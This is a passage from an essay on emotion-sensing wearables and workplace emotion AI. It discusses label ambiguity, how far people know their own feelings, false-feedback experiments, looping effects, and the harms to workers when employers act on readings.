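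Uncertainty about a label has two sources. A small sample of annotators may choose each label in different proportions than the population would, and hiring more annotators reduces this error. The population itself may also disagree about the label, and more annotators will not remove that disagreement. Inoshita calls this remaining ambiguity irreducible.

Suppose five annotators label a message. Two choose "confused", two choose "disappointed" and one chooses "neutral". The index for this sample is 0.64. The population might be divided in roughly this way, or most people might favour one label and the sample might be unrepresentative. With more than twenty labels to choose from, five votes are too few to tell which. Small samples also make a message look less ambiguous than it is. With five annotators, the index is on average a fifth too low. A model that labels the message "confused" with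 high confidence leaves out this disagreement, and its confidence does not measure how far people would agree.

The full argument runs as follows:

1. For a substantial share of individual cases, nobody can recover the irreducible ambiguity from a finite set of labels, however confident the system is.
2. If a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative determination of that quantity. Inoshita calls this the principle of interpretive non-delegation.
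3. So nobody should treat an emotion-sensing system's output as settling what the emotion means in those cases.
4. Among the remaining candidates, the person who has the emotion has the best access to its context, and leaving the decision with them does the least harm.
5. So the person has the final say by default.

Inoshita defends the non-delegation principle with the example of a scale marked in whole grams. If two objects differ by less than a gram, it would be a mistake to use the scale to settle which is heavier, because it is too coarse to show the difference even when it works properly.

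The argument has a gap between its first two steps. The principle applies to quantities that a system cannot recover even in theory, but Inoshita defines the meaning distribution as whatever the shares approach as the number of annotators grows. A developer who paid a thousand people to label the message could therefore estimate the split quite accurately, though the message would still be ambiguous. Inoshita recommends that systems show the distribution itself in ambiguous cases, and the principle gives no clear reason to distrust a display based on enough labels. In practice, nobody will hire a thousand annotators for each moment of Ana's day, so the limit is real, but it comes from cost rather than the nature of emotion.

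A more serious problem is that the distribution is made up of other people's labels, and how much those people disagree is weak evidence of how well Ana knows her own feelings. Suppose a thousand people all label a video of her in the meeting "stressed". The irreducible ambiguity is then close to zero, and Inoshita accepts that in such cases a measuring system may have some limited authority. But Ana is still keen, and she needs the final say most when every observer is wrong about her. If the observers instead split evenly between "stressed" and "excited", Ana may still have no doubt about which she is.

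The principle could even count against Ana. She can't recover the meaning distribution either, since she doesn't know how a thousand strangers would label her. If that failure disqualifies the device, it ought to disqualify her too. Inoshita replies that Ana's authority is procedural. It comes from bringing the context together and taking responsibility for the result, and doesn't require her to estimate anything. This reply is reasonable, but it rests on the access argument and on Moran, whom Inoshita cites. The fourth step therefore gives Ana the final say, and the steps about measurement only rule out the device. Inoshita acknowledges that the fourth step depends on unequal access to context, and leaves open what to do when several people share that context.

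The argument would also need adapting to wristbands. Its supporting studies use labels that people gave to text and pictures of faces, but panels of annotators don't label pulse traces. If a stress model learns from Ana's own answers, she is the only annotator, and the relevant uncertainty is how consistently she describes similar moments.

In a reading of "stressed, 97 per cent confident", the percentage is usually the model's estimate of the probability that the signal would be labelled "stressed" in its training data, not the probability that the person would recognise the description.

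### How well people know their own feelings

The access argument assumes that people can use their access to their own feelings. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that they often do this badly, even when calm and paying attention. He asks readers whether joy always feels the same, whether it is in the head or the chest, and whether emotional experience is anything more than bodily arousal. Most people find these questions hard. If introspection gave a clear view, answering them would be about as easy as saying how many wheels a car has.

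These questions concern the fine detail of experience, and Ana could get them all wrong and still be right that she is keen. In a plainer example from Schwitzgebel, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He considers it honestly and finds no anger, but concludes that he was wrong, as he usually is in such situations, because she reads his face better than he reads himself.

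It is hard to say how common such errors are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection points out that no accepted measure can override what people say about their conscious experience. Medical researchers have looked for such a measure for pain, but when a physiological marker disagrees with a person's report, it is not clear that the marker is more accurate.

Psychologists have much stronger evidence that people misjudge the *causes* of their attitudes. The same entry describes a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared pairs of stockings and did not realise that a pair's position on the table influenced their choice. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. The participants noticed only 28 per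 cent of the swaps. One said he had chosen the face in front of him because he loved blondes, when he had picked a dark-haired woman.

Experiments on arousal come closer to Ana's situation. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer gave volunteers adrenaline and told them it was a vitamin. Each volunteer then sat with an actor who acted cheerful or angry. Volunteers who had not been warned about the side effects tended to share more of the actor's mood than those who knew why their hearts were pounding. The effects were modest, and later researchers had trouble repeating them. In 1974 Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron found that men who had just crossed a high, swaying bridge were more likely to phone a female interviewer than men who had crossed a low, solid one. They concluded that some of the men had mistaken fear for attraction.

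So Ana's keenness might be nerves that she has interpreted generously, though the wristband couldn't show that. The volunteers in the adrenaline study were wrong about why their hearts were racing, but they may really have felt cheerful. Herzberg similarly distinguishes the feeling of an emotional response from the representation of what the feeling is about. A person could be right about the feeling and wrong about its object or cause.

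Some people have persistent trouble identifying and describing what they feel, which psychologists call alexithymia. Surveys suggest that it affects roughly one adult in ten. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, so the evidence for it still depends on what people say about themselves. Alexithymia is nevertheless a problem for the access argument, because having the relevant information is of limited use to someone who can't interpret it. A person with alexithymia might welcome a device that suggests they are upset.

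De Vlieger and Giustina argue in *Introspection of Emotions* that people come to know an emotion in stages, and that in the most basic stage they are aware of the feeling without classifying it. If so, someone with alexithymia may still be able to tell that a suggested word doesn't fit. They may also want to leave the feeling unnamed. A person's final say should therefore include the right to answer "I don't know", and a system should not respond to that answer by filling in its own label.

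### Why a fallible person can still be the default

Introspection is unreliable, but that would justify trusting a device over its wearer only if the device were more reliable. The evidence on today's stress wristbands gives no reason to think they are.

A defender of future devices could reply by pointing to thermometers. People first judged hot and cold by touch, and instrument makers checked early thermometers against those judgements. Thermometers later became more accurate than touch, and people began using them to correct it. A model trained on thousands of Ana's answers might similarly be more accurate than any single answer, particularly one she gave in a hurry.

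If Ana taps "calm" by accident, a model that knows her habits might well be right to flag it. Thermometers could be trusted over people's sense of warmth because scientists could check them against other effects of heat, such as expanding metal and boiling water. But felt stress has no agreed effect of this kind, so the best available check on the model would be what Ana says when she reconsiders, which leaves the decision with her.

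The default is also easy to follow, since the manager can usually just ask Ana how she feels. Others can still give her evidence that she is mistaken. A friend may say "you've been snapping at everyone since lunch", and Ana should take that seriously. The default requires only that they raise the evidence with her before anyone treats the matter as settled.

### When a manager believes the wristband

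Suppose the manager hears Ana's answer and trusts the wristband's reading anyway. Besides being a mistake, this could be testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice (Fricker, 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). Fricker takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge rightly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé. The dead man's father dismisses her by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He may mean well, but he relies on a stereotype of women as irrational. As a result, he misses the truth and wrongs Marge as a person capable of knowing things.

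Ana's case fits the definition only in part. She gets less credibility than she deserves, because stress scores are weak evidence of feelings. But a manager who thinks wristbands are accurate may have no prejudice against Ana, and would dismiss anyone in the same way. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that data systems can reduce a person's credibility without doing them an injustice. If a door log shows that an employee arrived at ten, her manager can reasonably doubt her claim that she arrived at nine. A stress score, unlike the log, is poor evidence, so a manager who relies on it is at least careless.

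The case becomes an injustice in Fricker's sense if the manager would have believed someone else. He might accept a senior man's explanation that excitement caused his high score, but assume that a young woman who says the same is hiding her nerves. The reading then makes his stereotype look like a fact, much as the father's remark did. Prejudice about a person's role can also discredit them. LibreTexts' *Epistemic Injustice* calls this role-based testimonial injustice and lists disputes between supervisors and employees among its examples.

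Company policy could have a similar effect without a prejudiced manager. If a reading stands unless a supervisor changes it, Ana's own account has no effect until someone more powerful agrees with her. Pozzi (2023), in *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, objects to letting an algorithm decide how far to believe a speaker, and describes a woman in acute pain who was denied medication. The philosopher Stephanie Slack worries that inferring patients' mental states from their use of digital devices could make psychiatrists more likely to dismiss what patients say.

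Hummel argues in *Privilege Under Review* that writers on health AI make such charges too easily. Hummel asks for evidence that an injustice is occurring and that it makes the system undesirable on balance. An employer could collect some of this evidence by recording how often supervisors reject employees' corrections and comparing the rates by sex, seniority and disability. Without such a comparison, we can say that Ana's manager misjudged her, but not yet that he was prejudiced.

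The manager might also say that he doubts only Ana's honesty, not her self-knowledge. Few employees want to tell their boss that they are struggling. First-person authority doesn't resolve this doubt, because it covers only what people sincerely say. The wristband doesn't resolve it either, because it can't distinguish nerves from keenness. If Ana did conceal her nerves, she may have been entitled to, but that is a question of privacy, not of who knows best what she feels.

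### Denied anger, early panic and infants

Schwitzgebel's denial that he is angry about the dishes is a difficult case because he is sincere and apparently wrong. The access argument favours him only slightly, since his wife also knows much of the relevant context. Moran's account helps more. When Schwitzgebel asks himself whether he is angry, he may be deciding whether the dishes are worth being angry about, and concluding that they aren't. That answers the deliberative question, but it doesn't show that the anger has gone. His wife can reasonably believe that he is angry and leave him alone for an hour, but neither should expect their word to settle the matter for the other.

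When a man denies being angry, his wife is in a much better position than a wristband to question him. She sees his face, remembers earlier arguments about the dishes, and can discuss it with him. If an accurate device one day had comparable information, it could reasonably prompt him to think again. There would still be little reason to let it record "angry" against his denial, since little of value depends on having the record.

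When a device detects a panic attack early, its alert may conflict less with the wearer's own report than it seems to. Suppose a wristband alerts a man to changes in heart rate and breathing that preceded his earlier attacks. He feels fine and says so, but ten minutes later he panics. The alert was a correct prediction, and his report was true when he made it. The alert would contradict him only if it read "you are panicking". A message such as "your breathing has changed in a way that has come before earlier attacks" warns him without describing his feelings.

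Moran's argument offers little here, because the man can't prevent a panic attack by concluding that there is nothing to fear. His say over the device has to rest instead on the fact that he knows what his attacks are like and has to live with the alerts. He may decide that ten minutes' warning is worth a few false alarms, or that the warnings frighten him more than they help.

An infant can neither confirm nor reject a reading, so there is no report to defer to. Under Inoshita's principle, a carer still shouldn't treat a monitor's "distressed" as conclusive. The access argument would then favour whoever knows the child best, usually a parent. But a parent's authority differs from Ana's, because a parent can't avow the baby's feelings or take responsibility for them as Ana can for her own. The parent has to use crying, feeding times and any monitor readings to judge what the baby needs. A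 reading may be useful evidence, especially for a baby too ill to cry.

Children acquire first-person authority gradually. Wittgenstein suggested that a child who is hurt first cries, and that adults then teach the child words to use in place of crying. Parents often correct those words, telling an irritable four-year-old that she is tired, not angry, and they are often right. As the child gets better at describing her feelings, they correct her less. Parents who bought an emotion monitor for a baby should likewise give its readings less weight over time, so that a child who can explain why she is upset doesn't have to dispute them.

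## What being told a feeling does to the person

Giving Ana the final say on her feelings protects her only if the wristband hasn't already changed her answer. If she sees "Stressed, 82" on it just before her manager asks how she is, she may sincerely say that she is a little stressed.

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men pictures of naked women while playing sounds that they took to be their own heartbeats but that he controlled. The men rated a picture as more attractive when their supposed heart rate changed as they looked at it, whether it sped up or slowed down. They seem to have treated any change as a sign that the picture had affected them.

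A reading could affect Ana in three ways. She could believe it and conclude that she is stressed, although she feels as keen as before. She could come to feel stressed, because the number worries her and her stomach tightens. Or she could start to watch and judge herself differently, checking the band before every meeting and thinking of herself as someone who copes badly.

Each effect needs a different remedy. Ana can drop a false belief once someone gives her good reason to distrust the band. But if the reading has led her to feel stressed, it has become true, and anyone who later checks it against her own report will count it as correct. Constant self-checking can do harm even if every reading is accurate.

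### False heartbeats

Valins's men judged photographs, not their own feelings, and most later research shares this limitation. Gray, Harrison and colleagues (2007) played people false heartbeats in a brain scanner (*Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*). A review, *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration*, describes a scanner experiment of this kind in which people rated the emotional intensity of faces, sometimes while squeezing a handgrip. They rated neutral faces as more intense when they were resting but heard a heartbeat fast enough for exercise, while the sounds made almost no difference when they were squeezing the grip.

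According to the review, people look for a cause of their apparent arousal. They attributed it to the exercise when they could, and otherwise to the face. Ana might likewise ignore a high reading after climbing the stairs, but in a meeting the only explanation at hand is the word "Stressed" on the screen.

Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, used touch instead of sound. They recruited 41 volunteers, who lay in a scanner while a device on the right wrist gave faint pulses. The pulses were 20 per cent faster than the volunteer's heartbeat, 20 per cent slower, at about the same rate, or absent. Each condition lasted 20 seconds, during which the volunteer rated five faces on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive.

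On average the pulses made no difference to the ratings, but they did affect how ratings changed within each 20-second block. Under the fast pulse, people rated negative faces more and more negatively. Under the slow pulse, their ratings of both positive and negative faces drifted towards neutral. Their heart rates did not change to match, so the effect probably came from how people interpreted the pulses.

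That result is fragile. The researchers turned to the time-based analysis because their first analysis found nothing and a plot of the data suggested a trend. Even in the strongest trend, a face's position in the block explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Pulses at the volunteer's own average rate also changed the ratings of positive faces, by more than the slow pulse did, which is odd if what matters is whether the heart seems fast or slow. Patchitt and colleagues suspect that the pulse felt wrong because it was perfectly regular, unlike a real heartbeat.

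Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, asked 48 people to read out 36 everyday scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, and to talk about how they would feel. Software secretly made their voices sound happier or sadder in their headphones, and their judgements of how they would feel moved in the same direction. The effect disappeared in people who noticed the change, and in people who didn't report noticing but whose own voices shifted to compensate for it.

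So a bodily signal seems to influence people when they take it to be their own. People can easily take a wristband's reading this way, since the device sits on their arm and displays the result as theirs. But the speakers were predicting their feelings in imaginary situations, and a sad-sounding voice is a more familiar cue than a number out of 100.

### Deferring to a label

The most direct study of emotion-sensing systems is *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by the psychologist Victoria Hollis and colleagues. They began by surveying 188 people. Many wanted a device that would track their stress and emotions automatically, and many expected it to measure their emotional experience objectively. Hollis's doctoral thesis, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (2018), adds that respondents who wanted to track calories or their use of time mostly wanted to improve or reach a goal,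 while those who wanted to track stress or emotion more often hoped to understand themselves. One wrote that they sometimes couldn't tell what their own emotions were. Such a person already expects the device to identify their feelings better than they can.

The researchers then tested 64 people with a system that measured their skin conductance and gave them feedback on it. In the version Hollis describes, the wearer pinches a small sensor between thumb and forefinger, and a smartwatch vibrates whenever skin conductance rises. The researchers told some participants that the signal showed they were "alert and engaged" and others that it showed they were "stressed". A control group received no interpretation.

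The framing reliably shifted what participants said about their own emotions. Many said they had tried to test whether the system was right, but they deferred to it anyway. Some set aside their own view because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

The participants were partly right to trust the sensor over themselves, since people can't normally sense small changes in how well their skin conducts electricity. But "alert and engaged" and "stressed" fit a rise in skin conductance equally well. The sensor was better than the participants at detecting sweat, and they treated it as if it were also better at naming the feeling.

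It is harder to say which effect the experiment captured. Someone who reports feeling stressed after several vibrations may have become stressed, or may be repeating the system's word. Measuring skin conductance again would not settle the question, because it would rise in either case. Participants in a laboratory may also give the answer they think the researchers want. In all three cases, though, the person's self-report changes, and developers check their devices against self-reports.

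Testing a device on yourself is also a limited way to check its accuracy. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write about emotional experiences while a meter supposedly rated how positive or negative the text was. The meter moved at random, but people still came to trust it. The study used text, not body signals, but the same probably applies to body sensors, because emotional experience has so many sides that a person looking for a match with the meter can usually find one.

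Hollis's thesis includes a follow-up in which 139 students took a difficult maths test while wearing the vibrating watch. This time, every student learned that a vibration meant rising stress, but the stated purpose of the system varied. Some were told it was for reducing stress, some that it was for reducing stress with a breathing exercise, and some that it was for learning about themselves without needing to fix anything. A control group was given no purpose. Anxiety rose by about five points on a 30-point range, and the stated purpose made no reliable difference.

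One student liked the vibrations as a reminder to breathe, while another found them patronising and said it was like being told that he or she was failing the test. The experiment doesn't contradict the 2018 result, since nobody learned that the vibration meant engagement. It also can't show whether the watch made anyone more anxious, because every student wore one and a hard test is stressful anyway. But it suggests that a reassuring paragraph in the instructions will do little to soften the word "stress".

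Hollis also cites an earlier test that did include people without feedback. In 2013, Diana MacLean and colleagues studied MoodWings, a wearable that displays the wearer's stress as it happens and is meant to help them manage it. People who received the feedback reported more stress than those who received none. If their reports were sincere, the device had made them more stressed.

### A shirt designed to be doubted

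If clear labels lead people to defer, a vaguer display might leave more room for their own judgement. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) tried this with Ripple, a shirt that displayed no numbers or emotion words, only three thin stripes on the upper sleeve. When the wearer's skin conductance rose suddenly, the stripes turned from grey to white, then faded back over about nine minutes.

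The designers deliberately gave wearers reasons to doubt what the shirt displayed. The software was crude, so sweat from exercise also set off the stripes. The threads responded to heat, so sunshine could turn them white and a cool breeze could stop them from changing. One button turned the stripes on and another turned them off, so a wearer could fake a reaction or hide one. The researchers explained all this to 17 people, most of them in pairs of friends or spouses, who then wore the shirt for 8 to 20 hours over two days.

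Few participants in Howell and colleagues' study questioned whether the color-changing stripes on their shirts had anything to do with their feelings. They attributed some of the changes to cycling, sunshine and body heat, but the researchers saw nobody use temperature to deny that a change was emotional. Two participants found no pattern at all. Others readily connected the stripes with a job offer, a frustrating customer or an Olympic gymnastics routine.

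People were also affected when their shirts didn't change. A woman the researchers call Erika noticed that her shirt stayed grey while her husband's kept changing, and thought, "Oh my God, I have no feelings." When hers finally changed, she was delighted, and her husband told her she wasn't "broken and unfeeling". Another participant, Jennifer, took the lack of change in her shirt as confirmation that she was not an emotional person. In an earlier study by the same group, a father holding his crying baby worried that his unchanged shirt meant he lacked empathy.

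Skin conductance doesn't rise when someone is calm, tender or quietly sad, so the stripes could not show those feelings, and all three wearers wrongly concluded that they had none. People's skin also differs in how strongly it reacts, so even if the shirt was working correctly when it upset Erika, her comparison with her husband was poor evidence of which of them felt more.

Howell and colleagues suggest that the shirt's vagueness made it more authoritative. Wearers could have dismissed a display that wrongly said "angry", but a stripe that might mean anything can never be clearly wrong, so they could read their own fears into it and then treat those fears as data. This counts against relying on wording alone. "Your body is more activated than usual" avoids a false claim about what Ana feels, but if she already suspects that she copes badly with meetings, she may read it as "stressed".

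The same researchers cite an earlier display, MoodLight, a lamp that shifted from blue through purple to red based on the combined skin conductance of two people. Jaime Snyder and colleagues reported in 2015 that none of their participants questioned whether the lamp reflected their inner state, even though one colour could not accurately represent both people if one was excited and the other was calm.

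Neither study measured how common such reactions are. Howell and colleagues chose a few episodes to examine closely, and they say that some wearers may have kept their doubts to themselves out of politeness. Two days is also short, and a wearer might stop noticing the stripes within a week or learn from repeated bad guesses to ignore them. The participants were also curious about a new gadget that researchers had given them, whereas someone who buys a ring to track sleep may barely look at its stress score.

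The shirt also helped some wearers. One couple used a change in the stripes to start a friendly conversation about the stress of moving house. Another wearer, angry on the phone with his internet provider, was struck by how physical his anger was. In both cases the wearers already knew what they felt, and the stripes prompted them to think or talk about it. Erika didn't already know what she felt, so she used the shirt to find out.

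### Hacking and the looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking had a general explanation for this sort of change. In "Making Up People" (1986) and later work, he pointed out that classifying people can change them, unlike most other things. Calling something a quark makes no difference to the quark, but a person who learns that she belongs to a category may act differently, notice different things and reinterpret her past. If enough people do so, typical members of the category change too, and the experts have to revise their description. Hacking called this the looping effect.

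Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. When American psychiatrists began diagnosing it more often in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, the average was 17, and psychiatrists had come to expect large numbers. Hacking did not think the patients were faking. They were unhappy, and the diagnosis gave their unhappiness a particular form.

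Ana's band could start a smaller loop. She sees "Stressed" in several meetings and begins to think of herself as anxious at work. She then prepares too much, speaks less and notices every flutter in her chest. A colleague who remembers her as keen may eventually think of her as anxious too.

A wristband's readings can also influence the data used to judge and retrain it. Suppose the band shows "stressed" on 100 occasions, and Ana would have agreed with 40 of those readings if someone had asked her before she saw the screen. If she sees the screen first and defers to it on a third of the other 60, she will agree with 60 in total. The band's accuracy appears to rise from 40 to 60 per cent, though the band has not improved. If the company then retrains the band's model on her answers, it trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

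This further weakens the comparison with thermometers. Ana's considered answer is the best check on the model, but once she has seen the reading, her answer is no longer independent of it. To measure a model's accuracy, developers would have to ask people how they feel before showing them the reading.

Hacking's examples, however, involve doctors, clinics and years of attention, while the studies of displays lasted between a single session and two days. Ordinary use may have little effect. The Dutch students who wore Garmin bands for 85 days rated their own stress, and their ratings barely matched the bands' stress scores. If they had checked the scores often and adopted them, the two should have matched better. They may not have looked at the scores, which is common among people who wear wristbands.

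Longer studies of mood tracking have given mixed results, but most asked people to log their own moods without a sensor, so they bear on self-monitoring rather than on whether people believe a device. In Hollis's thesis, one group of volunteers spent 21 days using a mood-logging app that encouraged them to feel more positive, another used a version that encouraged accurate self-knowledge, and a control group only filled in surveys at the start and end. Well-being did not differ reliably between the groups.

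People who are already unwell may be more vulnerable. Hollis describes a trial by Maria Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues in which people with bipolar disorder who used an app that only monitored them ended with more depressive symptoms than a comparison group. In another study, people with depression who logged their mood by daily text message reported declining mood over the study, relative to controls.

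One possible reason comes from a theory of self-awareness that the psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund proposed in 1972. They argued that people who turn their attention to themselves compare what they find with a standard. If they fall short, they feel bad, then try harder, lower the standard or stop paying attention to themselves. A stress score comes with a standard, because almost everyone assumes that lower is better. People can meet a daily step target by walking more, but worrying about a stress score is likely to raise it.

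Hollis found some support for this in the maths test. Students who were told the aim was to know themselves better felt more successful afterwards, and were more interested in using the tracker again, than those told it was to reduce stress. Their anxiety was no lower, so the benefit was in how they judged themselves.

### Calming feedback and benevolent deception

If a false signal can make people feel worse, it might also make them feel better. In 2016, Jean Costa and colleagues presented EmotionCheck, a wearable based on this idea. It simulated the feeling of a slow heartbeat, regardless of the wearer's actual heart rate, to try to keep anxiety down.

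PsyPost describes a similar experiment, in which two groups of 25 people wore a wristband while preparing to give a speech to strangers. Both groups believed it was monitoring their blood pressure. The band stayed off for one group and vibrated for the other, like a heartbeat slower than the wearer's own resting rate. Anxiety and bodily arousal rose less in the group that felt the vibrations. According to Patchitt and colleagues, skin conductance also rose less, but heart rate was no different. Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found in two studies that a fast artificial heartbeat could instead raise both anxiety and heart rate.

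People might also benefit from accurate feedback. In *Live Biofeedback in Electronic Markets*, a study of financial decisions, participants who saw live feedback from their own bodies felt more aroused, but they also suppressed their emotions less and made better decisions. They had practised with the feedback beforehand, which few wristband buyers do.

The argument for a false but soothing display is that seeing a slow pulse on her wrist helps someone who wants to be calm before a speech, and she is mistaken about her heart for only a few minutes. Friends do something similar when they tell a nervous speaker that she looks completely relaxed.

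The speech experiment supports this argument less than it first appears to. The researchers misled people about the wristband's purpose, but the vibration itself was not a statement about their bodies. A slow rhythm can soothe people, as rocking soothes a baby, without their believing anything false about their hearts. A screen that displayed "62 beats per minute, calm" to someone whose heart was racing would be different, because it would give her a false statement about her own body.

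A wearer might act on a falsely reassuring reading. A man who relies on changes in his breathing to warn him of a panic attack would miss the warning, and someone with a heart condition might decide not to call a doctor. The wearer would also become worse at judging how she feels, because she would be weighing her own sense of it against evidence that someone else had falsified. A friend's white lie does less damage because people know that friends flatter and can allow for it, whereas people who buy a sensor expect a measurement.

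Consent could remove much of the objection, because an anxious speaker who knowingly chose a band that gives her a slow pulse would not be deceived. But the pulse might then stop working. In the voice experiment by Goupil and colleagues, the altered signal lost its effect on people who detected it. However, knowing in advance that a band gives a false pulse is not quite the same as detecting the deception while it happens, and people may still relax to a rhythm they know is artificial.

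Honest methods can also calm people. In *Efficacy of a Vibrotacticle Breathing Pacer in Presence of a Cognitive Stressor*, Miri, Jusuf and colleagues tested a device that vibrates to pace the wearer's breathing during a mental task. It reduced anxiety by about a third of a standard deviation compared with a control group, a modest effect, without giving wearers false information about their bodies. Another approach is to tell people something true about arousal. In 2010, Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues found that students did better on a graduate entrance exam when they learned to see their arousal as helpful.

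Since honest methods exist, a company has little excuse for secretly showing people false readings. A wearer could reasonably ask for an artificial pulse herself, as long as she could still see her real one and the device never presented the artificial one as a measurement. Her employer should not be able to turn it on.

A flattering label is a harder case because it need not contradict any measurement. Hollis and colleagues suggest in *On Being Told How We Feel* that future systems could use framing effects. A company might, for example, show "alert and engaged" whenever skin conductance rises. Ana would be pleased, and the label would happen to be right. But a colleague frightened of the manager would have the same signal and see the same label. If she believed it, she might ignore a feeling that gave her good reason to complain or leave.

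## When other people act on a reading

If only Ana sees the reading "Stressed, 82", she can ignore it and go on with the meeting, but if her manager sees it, he may give the next presentation to someone else, and she may never find out why. The reading is equally wrong in both cases, but in the second she bears the consequences of a decision made by someone with power over her work.

How bad an error is therefore depends on what the other person does about it. If every alert leads to the same response, that response does more good than harm when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C, where p is the share of alerts that are right, B is the good the response does after a right alert, and C is the harm it does after a wrong one. In an ordinary week, 39 per cent of the alerts from Ana's imagined band were right, so B has to be more than about 1.6 times as large as C. A manager who quietly asks Ana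 whether she wants more time to prepare easily meets this condition, because the question does little harm if she is fine, but a manager who takes her off the project probably doesn't.

The formula doesn't account for who gains and who loses. When Ana wears the band for her own purposes, any gain or loss is hers. When her employer runs it, the company may protect a sale by keeping her away from a client if the band labels her "stressed", while she loses a chance to be noticed. The sum can favour the company even if she ends up worse off whether the reading is right or wrong.

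| Error | At work | In care | In safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The worker has to explain herself, or loses tasks | The patient faces questions, treatment or even detention without needing them | The driver loses time and perhaps pay, and may start to ignore alarms |
| Missed state | An overloaded worker gets no help, and the record makes her complaint look false | Staff leave a distressed patient alone | The driver and other people on the road get hurt |
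| Wrong label | An eager worker gets a reputation for anxiety | Staff treat pain as anxiety | The company disciplines a tired driver for carelessness |

Few of these errors harm the operator, and that affects which ones it will tolerate. A haulage company that is liable for crashes has reason to buy a very sensitive alarm, because its drivers are the ones who have to deal with the false alarms. An employer that would have to hire more staff if its wellness programme revealed overwork has reason to accept a device that misses it.

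### Systems at work in 2026

Most of the recent reporting starts from Ellen Cushing's 2026 feature in The Atlantic, *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* and Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* both summarise the products it covers. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* adds detail on Burger King's headset, and InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) adds detail on cameras in lorries.

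| System | What it analyses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MorphCast | Faces in video meetings | Labels participants with words such as "amused" or "impatient" |
| MetLife's call-centre software | Agents' voices | Shows a coffee cup on screen when an agent sounds tired |
| Patty, Burger King's headset assistant | Spoken words | Checks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" |
| Aware | Text in Slack messages | Scores messages for sentiment and "toxicity" |
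| Visage Technologies' lorry cameras | Drivers' faces | Looks for fatigue or lost concentration |
| Framery's office chairs | Heart rate and breathing | Estimates nervousness; the company has only tested them |

Only the chair takes measurements from the body. Patty arguably doesn't infer a feeling, since a cashier can say "please" while angry, though Burger King presents the result as a measure of friendliness. Employers do use body sensors, but often to detect physical danger. *Workplace wearables* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review by David Mendes and colleagues of 60 studies of devices that track movement, physiological signals and the surroundings. They found that the devices can help detect hazards, but there was limited evidence of a lasting fall in accidents.

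Nobody seems to have a good count of how many employers infer their workers' emotions. UMSI's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) puts the figure at over half of large US employers. That resembles an industry forecast, made some years earlier, that half of US employers would be monitoring staff wellbeing this way by 2024, so the figure may not come from an actual count.

Voice scoring has already produced a wrong reading with an innocent cause. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare provider, said she had struggled with technology designed to score her empathy because she has a hoarse voice (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) also reports that Kaiser has used AI to rate nurses' empathy and tone. A hoarse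 voice can distort an empathy score much as climbing stairs can distort a stress reading. Unlike Ana, who can wait for her pulse to settle, Pillion has to use her voice on every call.

### What fifteen workers described

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) gives the most detailed accounts from people subject to emotion monitoring. It draws on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 15 US workers in 2021. The paper uses "emotion AI" to mean software that infers feelings from any source. Six workers knew that their employers used it on them, and three of those six worked in customer service. The other nine described the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras, and then imagined that the same equipment could detect their emotions. The interviewers avoided the words "AI" and "surveillance" unless a worker used them first. The systems that workers described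 in detail analysed faces and voices, so the interviews apply to body sensors only by analogy.

The researchers sorted the workers' accounts using a list of privacy harms by two legal scholars, Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. The list covers discrimination and harm to a person's mind, body, finances, reputation, autonomy and relationships, and workers gave examples of every kind. One call-centre worker said a colleague's performance review had drawn on webcam emotion tracking, among other data, and suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied. Managers then began to doubt whether the colleague was up to the job. Another worker felt that the monitoring drained her physically.

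A healthcare aide told the researchers about a colleague whose employer used video and audio software to monitor how staff treated patients. The colleague was pregnant, felt low, and hadn't told anyone at work. When the employer raised her negative emotions, she felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain them. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. The story is second-hand and lacks the employer's side, but by the aide's account, the software correctly detected that the colleague felt low.

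An audit manager, one of the nine without direct experience, thought emotion data from such software could have helped managers at her company "build a case" against a woman they had dismissed without cause. She hoped the software would identify women whose emotions were "over the top". In a company like that, managers would use the reading to justify a decision they had already made, and would have little interest in whether it was accurate.

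A sample of fifteen people is too small to show how common any of this is, and Roemmich and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Nine of the fifteen were predicting how they would react, and people often predict their own reactions badly. The other six gave first-hand accounts, which deserve more weight because they show that these harms can happen.

### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in 1979 for the work of producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Her best-known examples were flight attendants, whose airlines trained them to be warm to passengers however the passengers behaved. She distinguished surface acting, in which the worker only puts on the expression, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel the emotion.

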